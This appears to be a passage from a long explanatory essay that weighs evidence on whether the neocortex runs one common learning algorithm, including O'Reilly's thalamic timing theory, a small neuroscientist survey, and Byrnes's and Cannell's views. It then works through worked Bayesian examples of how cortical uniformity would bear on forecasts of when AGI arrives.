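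The blotches are good evidence that expectations shape perception, but they do not favour predictive coding over other theories in which signals flow both up and down. Rao and Ballard's model differs from those theories because some of its neurons represent the prediction error itself. A stronger response to a surprising sound than to a familiar one isn't enough to show that the brain has such neurons, because neurons also tend to respond less to anything that has just been repeated.

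In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, who has a competing theory, finds the evidence for such neurons poor. The theory he criticizes requires predictions, outcomes and errors to travel in separate channels, which he thinks unlikely because the layers and neurons are so thoroughly interconnected. Citing reviews from 2018 and 2020, he says there is no significant evidence of this separation.

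He also objects that in standard predictive coding, only errors travel forward beyond the first stage, whereas higher areas plainly represent what is in front of the animal. This objection is weaker, because the higher level in the example above receives only an error from below, yet its estimate of 4.6 represents the feature. To settle this, physiologists would have to identify the neurons that project forward and find out what those neurons signal.

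### Errors spread over time

O'Reilly agrees that the cortex learns by prediction, but on his account the same neurons represent first the prediction and then the outcome, and the error is the change in their activity. With the numbers above, a neuron would be active at 6 and then, a fraction of a second later, at 10, so no neuron has to signal the difference of 4.

The timing comes from the thalamus. Cells in its pulvinar region receive many fairly weak inputs from higher cortical areas, which together produce a prediction. They also receive a few very strong inputs from lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and briefly impose the actual outcome. The pulvinar sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex. Another part of the thalamus does the same for the frontal cortex.

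Each connection then needs to detect whether activity rose or fell. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes compete at the connection, a fast one that strengthens it and a slow one that weakens it. If activity has just risen, the fast enzyme outweighs the slow one and the connection grows stronger. He argues that because signals run both ways between cortical areas, these local changes together closely approximate backpropagation.

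Jang, Flores, Zito and O'Reilly tested part of this in 2026. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons in living tissue outside the body for 200 milliseconds at a time, at one rate for the first half and the same or another rate for the second. After ten repetitions:

| First half | Second half | Change in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | Stronger |
| 50 per second | 25 per second | Weaker |
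| 25 per second | 25 per second | None |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | None |

The last row is the most informative. If neurons that are active together strengthen their connection, as the traditional view holds, constant rapid firing should have had the greatest effect.

This is an impressive match, but it concerns individual connections and not the circuit through the thalamus. It also doesn't show whether different cortical areas learn in the same way, and the theory's author helped to run the test. O'Reilly concludes that only his theory gives a sufficient account, a claim he calls "deliberately provocative". He argues partly from engineering that the cortex must approximate backpropagation, because no other learning method has matched it in artificial networks. Others have thought that the cortex does not use it, including a commenter on Zhu's post who listed the absence of backpropagation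 among the obvious differences between the neocortex and artificial networks.

O'Reilly doesn't treat the cortex as entirely uniform either. He accepts that the main output neurons, in the fifth layer, may have an additional, much faster form of learning that picks out whatever the current task needs. That would be a difference between layers, and it could be the same in every area.

### Ten computations or one?

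In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) doubt that any single circuit could account for what the cortex does. They write that nearly four decades after the idea of a canonical circuit appeared, there was still no consensus that one existed, either anatomically or functionally. They suggest that the search for one may be misguided, and an accompanying list gives ten different computations the brain might combine. For instance, the visual system might classify images quickly by pooling the responses of many feature detectors, while the prefrontal cortex might hold things in mind through self-sustaining patterns of activity.

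One of their supporting arguments is much weaker now. They observed that deep learning worked for recognising speech and images but had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. O'Reilly notes that backpropagation now trains large language models too. A single learning procedure can evidently support much more than pattern classification, although this does not show that the cortex uses one.

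Byrnes took the ten computations as a challenge and tried to derive them all from one algorithm. In his version, the cortex builds a large stock of small models, each of which predicts that other models or incoming signals will be on or off. Compatible models snap together, so "purple" and "jar" combine into "purple jar". He then goes down the list:

- **Working memory.** Active models fade gradually instead of switching off at once.
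- **Decisions.** The basal ganglia, which lie outside the cortex, strengthen whichever active pattern they associate with the most reward.
- **Sequences.** Every model can include predictions about time, so every area can learn sequences.
- **Variable binding**, which means attaching a particular item to a general role such as "subject". In "You jump", the model for "you" predicts a noun and the model for "jump" predicts a verb. A third model predicts a noun followed by a verb, and the three fit together.

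The reply shows that the list alone doesn't refute uniformity. Several of the ten might be the same process under different names, and Marcus, Marblestone and Dean themselves describe two, routing information and controlling signal strength, as common across many cortical areas. But Byrnes mostly offers sketches. He says he hasn't really looked into working memory or thought about variable binding in any depth, and he later warned readers about mistakes in the piece as a whole.

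The claim that the cortex runs one algorithm also risks being true only by definition. Byrnes's algorithm includes a method for compressing signals, a search through possible models, a mechanism for routing and perhaps some machinery for synchronizing regions, and any such collection can be called one algorithm. The claim has content only if every area has the whole collection, which nobody has shown. The visual cortex, for example, would need the machinery for variable binding even if it made little use of it.

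### Six neuroscientists out of 135

In *Survey on cortical uniformity*, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos tried to find out whether most neuroscientists shared a view. They wrote to 135 invited speakers from two Society for Neuroscience conferences and received six replies. Each of the three questions asked for a choice between two rather extreme statements, and not every respondent answered all of them.

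| Question | Closer to uniformity | Further from uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cortex a repetition of a few simple structures, or does each area have its own building blocks? | 1 | 3 |
| Does the genome specify only the layout and general connections of the areas, or also how each one processes information? | 4 | 1 |
| Would understanding one area almost explain the rest, or does each need in-depth study? | 0 | 6 |

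The comments under *Survey on cortical uniformity* include a calculation of what the first result implies. It starts by assuming that p, the share of all experts who would choose the repeated-structures answer, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. One vote for and three against turn this flat distribution into a Beta(2, 4) distribution, whose density is 20p(1 − p)³. The area under that curve above p = ½ is 6/32, so there would be about a 19% chance that most experts favour repeated structures.

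The calculation assumes that the four respondents were a random sample of the profession, which is almost certainly false given the 4% response rate. People with strong opinions may have been more inclined to reply, and one commenter suggested that specialists who study the fine details of particular regions may be reluctant to call those regions alike. Sevilla and Villalobos did not consider the sample representative and asked LessWrong readers to predict what a larger survey would find.

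The second and third rows are more compatible than they first appear. If cortical areas learn by the same rule from different inputs, the genome doesn't need to specify how each area processes information, but a researcher who understood one area would still have to study what the others had learned.

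## What would a common algorithm imply for when AGI is built?

Before Zhu learned about deep learning, he thought the brain most likely relied on a mishmash of specialized abilities accumulated through evolution. Intuitive pattern recognition had always seemed to him the most mysterious part of intelligence, and he thought that recognizing an image, saying a sentence and choosing a move in Go might have nothing in common. He writes in *How uniform is the neocortex?* that he was "very surprised" to learn that one general method had worked for all three. The method is to train an artificial neural network on a lot of data by gradient descent, which means repeatedly making small changes to the network that reduce its errors.

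### From Go to the cortex

Zhu's argument has three steps:

1. One general method matched or beat people at classifying images, synthesizing speech and playing Go.
2. So simple, general learning algorithms exist, and abilities that look unrelated can come from the same one.
3. If such algorithms exist, the cortex is more likely to use one than it seemed before.

He isn't claiming that the cortex works like an artificial network. But the third step needs a reason to think evolution would have found a general algorithm, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015), the post that inspired much of Zhu's thinking, offers one. Cannell argues that extra genetic information takes resources to copy and that simple solutions are exponentially easier for evolution to find. A genome can specify every connection in a tiny brain, but it has to build a large one by repeating simple patterns.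 Cannell admits that these considerations are hard to quantify.

Go is the most important of the three examples. The ferret experiment concerned only sensory areas, so someone could accept it and still doubt that planning uses the same algorithm. Zhu points out that judging a Go position is unlike sensing, because a player's intuition condenses a lot of strategic reasoning and a small change to the board can reverse the judgement. He had not expected the methods that worked for the senses to be enough for Go.

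One objection is that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible future moves, so its victories are not purely intuitive. Zhu answers by citing the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, when its network chooses moves without lookahead. The network alone scored 3,055, against 5,185 with search. AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that beat the European champion 5–0, scored 3,144. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone should win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan, but only about one in 200,000 against the full AlphaGo Zero. Pattern recognition alone evidently produces strong play in Go, though search adds a great deal. The network also learned by imitating moves chosen through search during training, so its intuition comes partly from search.

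People also disagree about how far deep learning is a single method. Zhu calls it general because engineers solve most problems with a few standard tools, many from the 1990s, and then supply data, an objective and a lot of computing power. A commenter replied that the details are hard to come up with and determine whether a system succeeds. AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, used two newer techniques, one from 2010 and the other from 2012. A critic of Cannell's post had similarly observed that engineers must adapt the architecture and settings to each task. Deep learning is therefore better evidence for a common learning rule than for a common computation.

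### Four forecasters

Zhu acknowledges that his argument is only as strong as the analogy between artificial and human intuition. If artificial neural networks capture only a small part of what people do when they spot a good move, then the networks' generality is weak evidence about the cortex. He conjectures that disagreement about this analogy is a major reason people disagree about AGI timelines, and he contrasts four people's views.

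| Forecaster | View of neural networks, as Zhu reports it | When to expect AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | An early type of deep network might replicate the function of the cortex | The 2020s |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | AlphaGo is evidence of algorithms that generalize well, as the human cortical algorithm does | Perhaps soon |
| Rodney Brooks, former director of MIT's AI lab | Deep learning is not capable of real perception or manipulation | In over 100 years |
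| Gary Marcus, psychologist | Deep learning is a "wild oversimplification" of a cortex with hundreds of distinct areas | In 20 to 50 years |

The pattern fits Zhu's conjecture, but four hand-picked people can't establish it. Someone who expects AGI soon for other reasons may also be inclined to compare networks with brains. Only Marcus cites the variety of cortical areas, while Brooks complains about what deep learning can do. Both doubt the analogy between networks and brains, but their forecasts differ by at least fifty years. Something else must explain much of that gap.

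### From one algorithm to a date

Zhu never published the post that would have connected his eight background questions to a forecast. The connection is presumably that if the cortex is uniform, one procedure produces most of human intelligence. Researchers would then have one thing to discover instead of dozens, so AGI should come sooner.

How much sooner to expect AGI depends on how far the evidence raises the probability of uniformity and how much uniformity would change the forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 30% credence in cortical uniformity, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the cortex is uniform as if it isn't. They also think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years if the cortex is uniform and a 20% chance otherwise.

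- Odds of uniformity before the evidence: 30 to 70
- Odds afterwards: 3 × 30 to 70, or 90 to 70, which is a probability of 56%
- Forecast before: 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 20% = 29%
- Forecast after: 0.56 × 50% + 0.44 × 20% = 37%

Fairly strong evidence about the brain has moved the forecast by eight percentage points, and even proof of uniformity would raise it only to 50%. There are several reasons to think the gap between the 50% and the 20% should be smaller.

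A single algorithm may be very hard to find. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant answer. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when Byrnes wrote. One reply to Byrnes adds that someone could explain the core of a modern large language model (LLM), a network trained on huge amounts of text, in a 30-page guide, even though these models took many years of research to develop.

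Copying the cortex may also not be enough to build AGI. Developers who knew its algorithm might still need equivalents of the basal ganglia, the hippocampus and whatever supplies the brain's goals. Having to develop these would delay AGI even if the cortex were perfectly uniform.

A varied cortex, on the other hand, would not necessarily make AGI late. Engineers might succeed without imitating the brain. Byrnes also argues that the instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, whether or not the cortex is uniform. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with that same brain design, unmodified. If this argument works, a simple enough recipe for general intelligence exists either way.

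Suppose these considerations bring the two conditional forecasts closer together, to 35% and 30%. The same evidence about the cortex would then raise the overall forecast from 31.5% to about 32.8%, which hardly matters.

Zhu treats the success of deep learning as evidence that the cortex is uniform. A forecaster who has already shortened their timeline because of deep learning would count that evidence twice if they shortened it again by the full amount because deep learning made the cortex look uniform. The ferret experiment doesn't have this problem, because forecasts based on AI progress don't already include it.

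### Cannell's universal learner

Cannell and Byrnes both believe that the cortex runs a general learning algorithm, so comparing them shows how much the hypothesis settles by itself.

Cannell favours the view that the brain is a "universal learning machine". In this view, the brain starts with a rough architecture, a reward system, a learning algorithm and a small library of simple innate circuits, and it learns every significant mental skill. He contrasts this with a view popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of programs that evolved for separate problems, such as recognizing faces or choosing a mate. He thinks deep learning systems are machines of the same general kind as the brain, since they become visual systems when trained on images and speech recognizers when trained on speech.

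If the algorithm is simple and engineers already have something like it, the main thing missing is computing power. In 2015, Cannell wrote that a single graphics chip could train a network of about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections. His figures for the human brain were 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, both 10,000 times larger. He thought AGI could arrive around the time artificial networks caught up with the brain, and that a large organization might soon be able to reach that point.

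The critic of his post was wary of the comparison, writing that people in AI seemed to have a habit of announcing that the brain works like whichever technique is currently popular. The critic argued that deep learning systems needed enormous amounts of data while people learn from much less, which suggests that people start with more built in. The critic also noted that damage to particular brain regions can cause specific disabilities, such as an inability to recognize faces. Cannell replied that this doesn't favour either view, because damaging a region damages its skill whether the region learned that skill or evolution built it in.

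In 2022 Cannell used his view to forecast when AGI would arrive. He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations per second, and a person reaches age 30 after about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁵ operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³, or one-thirtieth as many. Extrapolating the growth in computing power, he expected AI to become about as capable as humans between 2026 and 2032, and gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2032.

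*Foom & Doom 1* cites an estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, probably mostly during 2022. If both figures are right, a language model passed the human total around when Cannell made his forecast, without becoming AGI. This shows that matching the brain's computation isn't enough, but it doesn't refute Cannell, who allowed for about a factor of ten of uncertainty and said that new algorithms might also be needed. He later argued that GPT-4 fitted his theory because it was at least as capable as the brain's language areas on their own but lacked components for planning.

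### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes agrees that the cortex is more or less uniform and learns from scratch, but he thinks LLMs use the wrong kind of algorithm. In his view, their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. A person who hears something they don't understand says "huh?", whereas an LLM in training learns to say the same thing itself. Byrnes also argues that an LLM trained on no grammatical language would never produce one, though children created Nicaraguan Sign Language without having a grammatical language to copy.

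Byrnes writes that nobody knows what the cortex does instead. Dozens of theories about its layers disagree with one another, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. He therefore takes the uniform cortex as proof that a much better algorithm exists, but not as a sign that researchers are about to find it. In 2025 he guessed that it was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

The hypothesis has more effect on how suddenly he expects AGI to arrive. He thinks that once researchers have a cortex-like system that does anything impressive, they might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be about enough hardware to train a human-level system from scratch.

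Several replies to *Foom & Doom 1* dispute this. One critic expects weaker versions to come first, perhaps combined with LLMs, and to automate large parts of AI research on big computer clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another suggests the brain might depend on some twenty innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation should have been useful when it appeared, and engineers who had found only a few of them might already have an expensive or mediocre AGI. Byrnes answers that a half-finished artificial cortex would do nothing that LLMs couldn't do better, so nobody would notice it until it was nearly complete. That may be true commercially, but it doesn't explain why the last few innovations should be quick to find.

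Byrnes and Cannell also differ about the rest of the brain. In *My computational framework for the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, including the neocortex, and a part that steers the learning with built-in rewards and reactions. The steering part should make you feel bad if you lose a bet and can't repay a loan shark, but it has no concept of a bet or a loan. It does have its own crude sensory system, which recognizes a few things such as faces, spiders and sweet tastes. It might, for example, reward the cortex for looking at faces, and the cortex would then learn about people.

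Byrnes thinks a machine learning expert could program circuits like these today if neuroscientists worked out what each one does. He therefore doesn't expect them to delay AGI, but he would like researchers to understand them before the cortex, because a builder would need them to make the system safe. A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia suspected the reverse, that the cortex might do roughly what an LLM does and that the important things missing from LLMs are the brain's other parts. In that case AGI might be an LLM with additions, and the common cortical algorithm would already be in use.

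O'Reilly's account of backpropagation in the cortex, which also appears in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, likewise makes LLMs seem more similar to the brain than Byrnes thinks.

### What has changed since 2020?

The networks that impressed Zhu were separate systems built by a common method, but a single LLM can now translate, write programs and work on mathematics. This weakens the idea that such different abilities must each need their own machinery, though it doesn't show that evolution produced a common algorithm in the cortex. It also makes evidence from the brain less necessary to the argument that simple architectures could scale to AGI. The LessWrong reviewer's "major update" towards that view, recorded in *Reviews 2020*, could still be justified even if different parts of the cortex turned out to use different algorithms.

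Byrnes doubts that LLMs will become AGI. In 2025 he expected imitation to limit them roughly to what people already know, and thought they would remain research tools comparable to Google or a programming library. His test for AGI is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

A finished game of Go has a clear winner, so a program can play itself repeatedly and learn from every result, while a business decision may take years to prove right or wrong. Go, Zhu's most striking example, may therefore have been a poor guide to how easily other skills would follow.

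People who think LLMs will fall short may not need neuroscience to forecast when AGI will be built. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AGI requires another advance as big as the LLM. Alexander dates the LLM to 2017, nine years earlier, and applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time has even odds of lasting that long again. In its simplest form, if *a* years have passed since the last advance, the chance of another within *t* years is t / (a + t). With a = 9, that gives 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years.

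The rule is crude, and its answer depends on which past advance you choose. But it shows how someone could reject LLMs as a route to AGI and still take short timelines seriously. Alexander uses the brain mainly as a reason to expect AGI to use neural networks. He observes that LLMs still seem to improve as developers scale them up, so he would extrapolate their progress and assume that any new approach will continue that progress from where they stop.

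Neuroscience matters more to a forecaster who expects LLM progress to stall. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that AGI might arrive even then, and estimated the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later, cheap enough for many researchers to experiment. The commenter gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if current progress stalled.

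Another commenter asked why one lifetime should be the benchmark when evolution had also shaped the brain, using far more data. The answer depends partly on how much evolution built into the cortex. If the cortex starts out as a general learner with little built in, the computation it does in a lifetime is a reasonable guide to what training an artificial one would take. If evolution filled it with specialized procedures, engineers would have to rediscover them or use computation to repeat some of evolution's search, and the lifetime figure would be much too low.
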